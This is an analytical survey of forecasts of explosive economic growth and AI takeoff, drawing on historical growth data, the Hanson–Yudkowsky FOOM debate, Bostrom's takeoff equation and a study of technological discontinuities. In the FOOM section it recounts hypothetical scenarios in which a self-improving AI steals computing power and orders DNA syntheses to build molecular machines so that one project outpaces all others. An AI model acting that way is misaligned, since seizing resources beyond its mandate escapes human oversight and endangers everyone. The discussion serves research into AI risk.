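Hanson estimated the speed of a possible next mode by assuming that it would outpace industry by about as much as earlier modes had outpaced their predecessors. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three ratios in the table gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The precision is misleading, since the estimate rests on only three ratios, one of which concerns the brains of extinct animals. The estimate also changed a good deal with the method. When Hanson added separate exponentials instead, he got a doubling time of 15 years for industry and anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four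 years for the next mode. In an earlier announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998), he had put the next mode's doubling time between one month and four years.

The date of the next growth mode was even harder to estimate. Output doubled about nine times under hunting and seven or eight times under farming, but it had already doubled more than nine times under industry. By that measure, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

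Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The model he preferred predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the transition to industry 40 years too late. It has been less accurate for the twenty-first century. Around 2000, output was doubling about every 15 years, and the model implied that the doubling time would keep falling towards 6.3 years. Instead, output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. If 19 years is industry's real doubling time, the industrial economy grows only about 48 times as fast as the farming economy did, and Hanson's method predicts a doubling time of between four weeks and five months after the next transition.

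The transition to a doubling time of 2.3 weeks would still take time. In Hanson's illustration, the new growth mode first raises growth noticeably in 2041, by about 6 percent of its previous rate. Within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years. Increasingly strange economic statistics would give people a few years of warning if the new transition was as smooth as the industrial one. A transition as sharp as the one he found for farming would give less.

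### Roodman's random histories

Kremer's equations produce a smooth curve, but real history includes plagues, wars and lucky inventions that affect what comes later. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, added such shocks to a model of world output since 10,000 BC. The series starts at $1.6 billion a year, or four million people living on $400 each, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. In the model, the growth rate depends on the level of output, and random disturbances push output up or down at every moment.

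David Roodman ran the fitted model thousands of times from the same starting point. In one run growth explodes by 3000 BC, and in others it still has not by AD 5000. When he started from the actual output of 2019, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. That range accounts for chance and for imprecise estimates of the model's parameters, but not for the possibility that the model is wrong, and there are signs that it is. When Roodman predicted output at each date using only earlier data, the model underestimated it in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has overestimated it since 1990. His trend line also reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would require average growth of about 11 percent a year from 2019.

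Roodman uses a simple example to explain why growth accelerates. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Twice as many workers, machines and skills produce twice as much, and better technology doubles that again, so output rises to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which adds 4 to each input, raising it from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. If technology had stayed at its original level, output would only have doubled each generation.

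Roodman took the result as a sign that the economy is unstable and could shoot up or collapse, not that output would become infinite. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, his simulation produced a crash instead of an explosion. He thought AI was the most plausible cause of another explosion.

### Davidson's case for explosive growth

Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, asked in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) how AI could restart an acceleration that seemed to have ended. He defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 percent a year, enough to double it in about 2.6 years. He reviewed many economic growth models and the objections to them and found that the data supported two conflicting forecasts. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding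 up. Over a longer period, annual growth in total output rose from 0.03 percent around 5000 BC to 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent soon after 1900.

Davidson reconciles these trends by looking at what people did with extra output. Until about 1880 it fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Then families in rich countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, which broke this feedback loop. Capital and technology kept growing, but growth could not accelerate without a matching increase in workers. If AI systems could do the work of people, companies could turn output into labour by building more of them, which would restore the loop.

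This is a good answer to the objection that growth has slowed since about 1960, because it explains the slowdown while keeping the mechanism behind the earlier acceleration. It also makes the forecast depend on AI that can replace people across most of the economy, including in research. Davidson thinks growth will probably slow further without such AI. For decades the number of researchers has had to grow exponentially to keep incomes growing at a steady rate, and a population that grows more slowly will supply fewer new researchers.

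Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent, multiplying a chance of over 30 percent that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time by a chance of over a third that it then causes explosive growth. Much of the remaining doubt concerns bottlenecks. One essential task that nobody can automate could hold back the whole economy, as could slow experiments, scarce materials or regulation. Davidson also thought explosive growth unlikely before about 2041, because economic statistics showed no early signs of it. Economists in a survey he cites were much more sceptical. All were at least 90 percent confident that growth in income per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100, though the survey showed them only twentieth-century data and did not mention AI.

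*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objects that such forecasts depend on a "knife-edge" assumption. If doubling every input that investment can increase yields slightly less than double the output, growth eventually slows. If it yields slightly more, the growth rate rises toward infinity. The essay is right that a small change in this assumption reverses the long-run result, but explosive growth is possible anywhere above the threshold, while steady exponential growth requires a value exactly on it. Davidson uses this point against economists who assume that growth will stay at 2 percent. However, his own forecast needs a growth exponent well above 1, because an exponent just above 1 produces growth that is close to steady exponential growth.

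### How much anyone knows about ancient growth

The researcher Ben Garfinkel set out to check Kremer's claim and found very little evidence that growth had accelerated steadily before modern times. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020), he traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy and Jones told their readers "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Brad DeLong, who compiled the output series that Hanson used, still describes his longest-run figures to students as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses" in his course notes *WEEK 2* (DeLong, 2026).

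Kremer had anticipated part of this criticism. He argued that random errors in the population figures would hide the pattern he was looking for, because an estimate that is too low makes growth look too fast afterwards. This argument works for random errors, but not for errors that the estimators shared. He also got similar results from three other sets of estimates, but that agreement is weak support because scholars with little evidence tend to rely on each other's guesses.

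Paul Christiano, debating Garfinkel online, showed how much the case for accelerating growth depends on the estimate of the population in AD 1. If the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would have produced about 13,000-fold growth over the previous ten thousand years. Kremer's figures show only about 40-fold growth in that earlier period, so growth must have sped up between the first farmers and the Industrial Revolution. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low, and the population only doubled between then and 1500, that rate would have produced 100-fold growth in the earlier period. Given such poor data, this is close enough to 40-fold that there may have been no acceleration. Christiano provisionally accepted that the figures could be this far off.

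Garfinkel also tested whether the growth rate rose with population before 1700. His estimate of the growth exponent ran from about 0.8 to 1.5, which allows for anything from slightly slower than exponential growth to strongly hyperbolic growth. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly been attacking Kremer's exponent of 2, while any exponent above 1 leads to infinity. Roodman's own estimate, for output since 10,000 BC, was about 1.55. He is right about the mathematics, but his reply does not show that the exponent was above 1 before 1700, because Garfinkel's range for that period includes 1.

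Christiano and Garfinkel disagreed more about which explanation to favor when the evidence was unclear. Christiano preferred continuous acceleration with random ups and downs because it needs fewer assumptions than several separate revolutions. He also pointed out that the growth rate rose throughout the period after 1500, for which the data are better, instead of jumping from one steady rate to another. Garfinkel thought a single transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same. Foraging, farming and industrial societies seemed to him to grow in different ways, and some of the growth after 1500 came from a one-off event, the arrival of American crops such as potatoes and maize in the Old World.

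The evidence favours Garfinkel on the data, but this matters less for forecasts than one might expect. Roodman conceded that growth may have come in separate episodes, and noted that Hanson thought so too. That view had led Hanson to predict a doubling time of weeks. The blog post *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* (Cold Takes) points out that if a new growth mode has appeared before, another might follow. Garfinkel still saw less reason to expect an explosion than Kremer's curve suggests, and he is right that two or three past transitions cannot show how likely the next one is. Christiano concluded only "maybe, maybe not" from the history, but even that rules out much confidence that growth will stay near its present rate for centuries.

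### The Industrial Revolution at close range

Economic historians know far more about Britain between 1700 and 1850 than about the world in 5000 BC, and they have found that the Industrial Revolution there was slow. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, describes how estimates of growth fell. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole calculated that output per person rose by 87 percent between 1760 and 1831, or about 0.9 percent a year. In 1985 Nicholas Crafts put the rise at only 29 percent, or less than 0.4 percent a year. C. Knick Harley had already found, in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, that industrial output grew about a third more slowly than earlier estimates indicated.

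Historians lowered their estimates of Britain's growth before the middle of the nineteenth century but kept their estimates of how rich it was by then. Britain must therefore have started out richer than they had thought, and much of its lead over its neighbours must have dated from before the factories. The cotton and iron industries changed quickly, but they were small parts of the economy.

Newer annual estimates reach back to 1270. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2017) used them to calculate the trend in output per person for England before 1700 and Britain afterwards.

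| Period | Trend growth per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1663 | 0.03% | about 2,300 years |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 83 years |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 257 years |
| After 1822 | 1.03% | 67 years |

Growth sped up before the Industrial Revolution, slowed during most of it, and then rose to a lasting higher rate in the 1820s. Crafts and Mills chose the dates of the breaks partly by eye, and Gregory Clark's alternative series shows incomes around the time of the Industrial Revolution no higher than 400 years earlier. But neither version looks like a sudden jump. Total output accelerated more than output per person because the population was growing fast. Trend growth in total output peaked in 1857 at about 2.3 percent a year.

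People living at the time could hardly have noticed the trend. At Crafts's average rate for 1760–1831, income per person would have risen by about 15 percent over a working life of forty years, and yearly ups and downs would have hidden most of that increase. In 1798, Thomas Malthus argued that population tends to outrun the food supply, just as this was ceasing to be true of his own country. Adam Smith, writing a little earlier, thought Britain was following a path the Netherlands had taken long before.

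On a graph covering ten thousand years, the same events look like a vertical line. Both descriptions are accurate. The change took roughly one or two centuries, several human lifetimes but only a tenth to a fifth of the 909 years that the farming economy needed to double. If a transition caused by AI took the same fraction of today's doubling time of about 19 years, it would last two to four years. Transitions need not scale this way, but the comparison shows why the slow pace of the Industrial Revolution is poor evidence that the next transition would take a century.

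### Whole economies and single laboratories

This history is much better evidence about growth rates than about jumps. It shows that a growth rate that has lasted for centuries can rise to many times its old level, so a forecaster should not dismiss 30 percent growth just because nobody has seen it. Kremer's and Davidson's models also give a reason why AI might cause such a rise. Neither the history nor the models can show whether or when AI will be able to replace human workers, and the figures for ancient growth are too poor to support any date.

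The data are even weaker evidence about a jump inside one laboratory. Kremer's early population figures are a thousand years or more apart, so a change that took a month would look the same as one that took a century. World output also combines the output of millions of farms and businesses. A new method that made one business a hundred times as productive would barely affect the total until others copied it or the business grew very large. Hanson later used his growth modes in his debate with Yudkowsky, but a new mode could begin with either a jump in one place or many small improvements everywhere.

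Christiano suggested that an automated sector growing at a constant rate could eventually make growth in the whole economy accelerate rapidly. If the sector doubles every one to two years, it adds about 5 percentage points to the economy's growth by the time it makes up a tenth of output, and about 10 points one or two years later.

The Industrial Revolution shows that gradual change can still concentrate power. Wrigley quotes another historian's judgement that in the mid-nineteenth century Britain produced as much as the rest of the world combined in a series of key industries. Britain reached that position by growing slightly faster than its neighbours for a long time, not through a single invention or sudden leap. Germany and the United States did not seriously challenge it until late in the century.

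## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and Bostrom's account of takeoff, 2008–2014

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, about whether one laboratory could suddenly leave all the others behind, which is hard to judge from figures for the world economy. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within the century and transform the world. Yudkowsky expected a single AI system to improve itself within weeks or hours until it was far more intelligent than anything else, which he called going "FOOM". Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of a live debate from 2011 in about 700 pages.

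### One project or a whole economy

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to develop a set of tools that help improve each other, keep the improvements secret, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson wondered what could convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case to self-improving AI that Hanson knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later he lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team with a self-improving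 AI would be an exception.

Yudkowsky thought an AI that could rewrite its own code would differ from earlier sources of progress because it would be improving the system that makes the improvements. This had hardly ever happened before. Natural selection produced ever more complicated animals, but the animals rarely changed how natural selection worked. People invented writing and science, but they still think with the same kind of brain as the first farmers.

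Hanson tested this theory against history. If changes to the improver matter most, growth should have sped up far more when human culture began than when farming or industry did, but the speed-ups between his growth modes were similar in size. He also could not believe that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers much. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky suggested instead that farming led to regular trade, which led to records of debts and then to writing. That is plausible, but it gives no way to calculate how large the next speed-up would be.

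They also disagreed about whether one AI's improvements would spread to others. Hanson listed conditions that help a leader get far ahead, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and conditions that hold it back, such as rivals who can copy it. Yudkowsky accepted the list, but he expected AI designs to differ so much that one system could not use what another had learned. He thought even two AIs of the same design might form their concepts separately and end up thinking in different languages. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many varieties and then converge on a standard, which makes sharing easy.

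This stemmed from a disagreement about what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky thought that perhaps ten deep insights, or even one or two, separated the AI of the day from a superhuman system. Hanson thought a mind's ability came mostly from the knowledge it had accumulated. He therefore admired Cyc, the project to enter everyday knowledge by hand.

Hanson's alternative was gradual only in that many firms and people would advance together. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, with inventions building on each other over decades or centuries. But Hanson expected very fast growth to result. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later summary in which he predicts a transition of roughly a decade, followed by an economy that doubles every few months or faster.

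### "Flatline or FOOM"

In *Hard Takeoff*, a post of 2 December 2008, Yudkowsky explained why he expected a sudden takeoff. He compared ordinary progress to a bond whose owner spends the interest, so that the total paid out rises in a straight line, y = mt. If the owner reinvests the interest, the equation becomes dy/dt = my, and the money grows exponentially. Human progress was already roughly exponential, though the brains doing the research had not changed. He thought that if the researchers themselves improved, progress would either die out quickly or become explosive. Steady growth at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

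A reader pointed out that the bond equation does not support this, because the rate *m* can take any value and the equation has no threshold between slow and fast growth. Another reader observed that Yudkowsky had also said no mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff, so he had no grounds for ruling out one that lasted six months. Yudkowsky answered that predicting where an asteroid will go is harder than estimating how small a target the Earth is. He argued that human timescales are likewise a small part of all possible timescales, so an AI's takeoff would probably fall outside them.

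This answer is weak because the speed of AI is not drawn at random. As the second reader replied, people do all the early work on an AI and build the parts it runs on, so its progress starts out at a human pace.

Yudkowsky also gave more specific reasons to expect a sudden takeoff. In one example, an AI running on a thousand processors has planned improvements that will take it fifty years. It then rents or steals 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times as fast, the planned improvements take five years, and every later improvement also runs on the larger hardware. He added that neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, while processors in 2008 ran through two billion steps a second. People did not yet know how to use that speed for thinking, so the first good method might bring a very large gain at once.

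### The argument from evolution

Much of Yudkowsky's confidence came from human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same anatomy, yet people have been to the Moon. The fullest version of the argument is by Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and its main steps are these:

1. Natural selection improved the brains of our ancestors without any foresight, by preserving helpful mutations.
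2. Later improvements did not take vastly longer than earlier ones. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*.
3. So intelligence does not become drastically harder to improve as it approaches the human level.
4. Engineers can plan ahead, so they should find the later steps no harder than natural selection did.
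5. An AI that engineers itself becomes a better engineer as it goes, so its progress should accelerate.

Natural selection is a slow way to design things. In a population of 500,000, a mutation that gives its carriers a 3 percent advantage has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading to every member, and when it does, it takes around 875 generations. Natural selection has also produced very few freely rotating wheels, because half a wheel is useless, while an engineer can imagine the whole wheel before building any of it.

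The growth of the human brain also supports the argument. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. When a mutation made the brain more efficient, our ancestors could have kept the same abilities with a smaller brain that used less energy. Their brains grew instead, so better "software" must have made extra neurons more valuable. If the same holds for AI, better programs will make extra computers more valuable. Brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, whereas an AI might spread to thousands of times as many processors in minutes.

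**Culture explains much of the gap between chimpanzees and people.** No single human brain could have sent anyone to the Moon. People far outnumber chimpanzees, and language and writing let them build on what others have learned. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that a species crosses only once, this gap is a poor guide to what a still better brain could do.

Yudkowsky accepted that people had crossed such a threshold, but he doubted that they were far past it. Speech is a slow way to pass on a skill, while an AI might copy a skill completely in moments. He also thought chimpanzees would never understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer all their knowledge to each other. But he conceded that the first crude form of sharing might matter more than all later refinements, and that growth records could not settle the question. The objection therefore weakens the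 argument considerably but does not refute it.

In 2018, Paul Christiano objected that natural selection had not been selecting for technological ability. Chimpanzees do not have more offspring by being good at science, so small changes could have greatly improved their scientific ability without natural selection favouring those changes. Once our ancestors began to benefit from related skills, a few small changes had enormous effects. AI developers want useful abilities at every stage, so they should make the easy improvements early, and their progress should be smoother.

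Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this in *Hard Takeoff*. He wrote that if our ancestors had mainly changed how they used their brains, for instance by becoming more curious, he would not expect the same jump in AI, but would expect AI to become effective earlier than evolutionary history suggests. In 2013 he added that selection for intelligence had probably strengthened as people competed by outwitting each other, but that brain anatomy had still changed very little in a few hundred thousand generations. Such a small change is a good reason to think that a chimpanzee-like brain needs little redesign to become human. It does not address the point about developers, who would have to overlook something as valuable as scientific ability for the same jump to happen again.

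The evidence from evolution is also biased, because only planets where intelligence evolved have observers to study it. Yudkowsky relied here on an analysis by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. If intelligence required several extremely unlikely steps, those steps should be spaced fairly evenly through the history of the planets where it evolved. The time from *Australopithecus* to modern humans is too short a part of Earth's history to have included one of them. The bias could therefore hide how hard it was for *Australopithecus* to evolve, but probably not how hard it was for modern humans to evolve from there.

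### How much further improvement each gain buys

The philosopher David Chalmers restated I. J. Good's argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Chalmers used "AI" for human-level machines, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. The LessWrong Wiki gives the argument as three premises and a conclusion:

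1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that no catastrophe or deliberate decision stops the process. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still expect AI++ to arrive several decades after AI.

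Good's argument lacked a premise about how hard each new improvement would be, and Chalmers supplied one. His "proportionality thesis" is that an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the machines one can design. If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, 73 generations bring a thousandfold gain. Chalmers argued for the thesis on the grounds that modest differences in ability among people, such as the difference between Alan Turing and an average person, lead to large differences in what they can design. That suggests high returns within the human range, but it is weak evidence that high returns continue for 73 generations.

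Yudkowsky made this the central question of his 2013 paper. He called it the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much further an AI improves by using each gain in intelligence to seek the next. Like Turing, he explained it with a nuclear reactor, in his case the first one, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The team raised *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission caused, to 1.0006. The radiation then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold.

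The reaction grew that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged after a delay, and without them *k* would have been below 1. If *k* had reached 1.0006 on the immediate neutrons alone, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same growth would have taken less than a second and a half. For an AI, rewriting software is like the immediate neutrons, and building chip factories is like the delayed ones. If software improvements can sustain the process by themselves, takeoff could be extremely fast. Later writers call this a software intelligence explosion.

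Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. If *k* is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". For example, if improvement grows only with the base-10 logarithm of effort, a million units of effort yield 6 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 6 raises the result to only about 6.000003. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, a view Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson. If *k* is well above 1 with only software and existing computers, one system goes FOOM.

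Besides evolution, Yudkowsky drew on evidence about how research scales.

- **Chess by committee.** In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves, and won after four months. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that many brains combine less efficiently than one large mind would. But the crowd played much better than its best individual members and made Kasparov work harder than he ever had, which is also evidence for Hanson's view that groups can achieve a great deal.
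- **Closed laboratories.** Most laboratories shut at night so that their staff can sleep, while telescopes and particle accelerators run on a full schedule. Yudkowsky inferred that most research has to wait for people to think, and only some of it for equipment. Faster thinkers would speed up the first kind, until equipment became the limit there as well.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI gets around slow equipment by working out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular machines. Yudkowsky thought that if protein structure prediction was a purely intellectual problem, such nanotechnology was "liable to follow very soon". In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem for single proteins, but the molecular machines have not followed. Structure prediction was therefore not the only obstacle, though AlphaFold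 is a specialised program, so this does not show what a superintelligence could do with its predictions.

Yudkowsky presented the question as an open problem and did not calculate *k*. He said he could tell only that evolution showed no sign of sharply diminishing returns.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments to a much wider audience. It sums up the speed of takeoff in one formula:

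rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. It comes from the project's staff, from the rest of the world, and increasingly from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain in intelligence takes. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point after which the system contributes most of the effort.

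Let *I* be the system's intelligence, equal to 1 at the crossover, and let *t* be time in years. For simplicity, ignore the remaining human effort and suppose that the system's own effort equals *I*. If recalcitrance stays at 2, the formula gives dI/dt = I/2, whose solution is I = e^(t/2). Intelligence therefore grows exponentially, doubling about every 1.4 years.

If each gain also makes the next one easier, so that recalcitrance is 2/*I*, then dividing *I* by 2/*I* gives dI/dt = I²/2, whose solution is I = 1/(1 − t/2). This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2, as in the simple version of Solomonoff's model, and *I* reaches infinity at two years. The table also includes a case in which recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence. In all three cases *I* initially grows at the same rate.

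| Recalcitrance | Equation | Growth | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with intelligence (2*I*) | dI/dt = 1/2 | Linear | 1,998 years |
| Constant (2) | dI/dt = I/2 | Exponential | 13.8 years |
| Falls with intelligence (2/*I*) | dI/dt = I²/2 | Hyperbolic | Just under 2 years |

The formula is more a way of organising the question than a testable theory, because intelligence has no agreed unit and recalcitrance is whatever number makes the two sides match. The prediction depends on Bostrom's reasons for expecting recalcitrance to be low around the human level. He argued that a system might be missing only one insight, that it might have plenty of spare computing power to use, and that once it could read well it might learn from whole libraries.

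Bostrom concluded that a slow takeoff, over decades or centuries, was improbable. A fast takeoff, lasting minutes, hours or days, would leave people hardly any time to react, and the leading project would probably finish before any rival started. A moderate one, lasting months or years, would leave some time to respond but perhaps not enough to build new institutions. The prospect of an AI suddenly gaining knowledge by reading the world's libraries is now a weaker reason to expect a jump, because developers train AI systems on much of the world's text long before the systems reach human level in every field.

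### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that Good, Chalmers and Bostrom had not given nearly enough evidence for such an extraordinary claim. One of his main objections is that good ideas become harder to find. Economists have calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

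That large increase accumulated over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more research than the last. If machines did the research, and each doubling of chip density also doubled how much research they could do, each doubling would take about 57 percent as long as the one before. Diminishing returns slow an explosion, but they prevent it only if they are steep enough to cancel the growth in research effort. The historical figures suggest that they are not steep enough for chips, provided that factories can produce the new designs quickly enough.

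That condition leads to Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks. If AI does nine tenths of a project instantly and the last tenth goes no faster than before, the whole project is only ten times as fast, however intelligent the AI becomes. Yudkowsky had answered a similar objection by saying that people would invest in whatever was holding research up. This is true, but he also admitted that new instruments take much longer to build than software takes to rewrite. A tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into a year, so bottlenecks are a much better argument against a takeoff within days than against one within years.

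Thorstad also pointed out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in performance in weather forecasting and several other fields, as it has in chess. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that steady gains on a test can have accelerating practical value. Measuring how much each gain in an AI's ability adds to the research it can do would decide the matter, but neither side had such measurements.

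### Whose picture later AI resembled

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) scores the two men's predictions against later AI and puts Hanson slightly ahead.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Systems that learn from text left it far behind |
| Which will come first, AI or computer copies of scanned brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | AI is far closer |
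| Will AI designs converge, so that improvements spread? | Probably not | Yes | Most leading systems use one design, the transformer |
| How much does computing power matter? | Much less than algorithms | A great deal | Progress has depended on enormous increases |

Yudkowsky's worst error was about computing power. He had guessed that a mind about as intelligent as a person could run on a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps on one from 1996. In 2011 Hanson said that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. Neural networks began to succeed in much this way in 2012.

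Some of the scoring is open to dispute. Several commenters would have given Yudkowsky more credit on sharing, because developers usually train a new system from scratch instead of transferring what an old one has learned. The importance of human knowledge is even harder to judge. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go in 2017 without studying any human games, as Yudkowsky might have expected. Language models, which are far more general, learn from vast amounts of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content, although they learn it by a general method and nobody has to enter it by hand.

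Several companies have since built systems of similar ability, and new techniques spread quickly among them, which also seems closer to what Hanson expected. This does not refute Yudkowsky, who expected the sudden rise to begin only when an AI could do AI research as well as its makers.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw that developers would get general abilities by training very large networks. Hanson had favoured a hand-built store of knowledge, and Yudkowsky an elegant program that could read and rewrite its own source code. A reader who commented on *Hard Takeoff* came closer, suspecting that a working AI's code would be fairly short and already well optimised, while its mind would be a vast collection of learned numbers and connections. Such an AI might gain little from editing its code and be unable to understand its own network, but the reader thought it could still build a better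 successor.

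## Counting sudden jumps in past technologies, 2015–2021

Hanson argued from farming and industry and Yudkowsky from human evolution, but neither knew how often a technology jumps far ahead of its past trend. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts spent about five years looking for such jumps and measuring them. Anyone who predicts a sudden jump in AI ought to have a specific reason if such jumps are rare, but needs no special explanation if they are common.

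### How to measure a jump in years

The group collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. AI Impacts (2019) used no formal procedure to choose among them and warned that the sample was probably heavily skewed towards large jumps. The finished work covers 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, though Grace also gives the number of trends as 37.

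The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, minus the years that had actually passed. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an example. A measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 would normally have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years. For exponential trends the researchers counted doublings instead of units. If a measure used to double every *T* years and rises from *A* to *B* in *t* years, the size of the jump is

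T × log₂(B/A) − t

Because of the subtraction, a century's worth of progress in one day does not count as a jump if it follows a century without progress. That is reasonable for testing whether long trends hold, but people living through that day would experience the change as sudden.

The researchers called a jump "robust" if they judged that the new record lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. They did not count the jumps made by two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, as robust. Each gin appears to be more than a thousand years ahead of its time, but so few records survive from the period that the researchers may have missed the machines in between.

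### The ten large jumps

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reported ten events that caused a robust jump of more than a century. The sizes in the table come from the group's main research page, which gives no exact figure for the bridge.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
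| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
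| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists another five events that caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years: the warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, some pellets that a rocket shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper. A further 48 events were at least ten years, and often more than a hundred, ahead of the researchers' best guess at the trend, but the earlier trend was too unclear for this to be remarkable.

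Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large robust jump. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

### Nuclear weapons

In roughly the thousand years before 1945, explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT per kilogram to about twice as powerful, which is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT per kilogram. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 doublings, or some 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses slightly different data and estimates the jump at about 7,000 years of progress, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend.

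In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) suggests two reasons for the jump. Nuclear reactions release roughly a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and there is a wide gap between the best chemical fuel and the weakest nuclear one. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, so nobody could start with a weak bomb and improve it. By contrast, the first jet-powered cars to take the speed record were only a little faster than cars with ordinary engines, even though jet-powered cars had far more potential.

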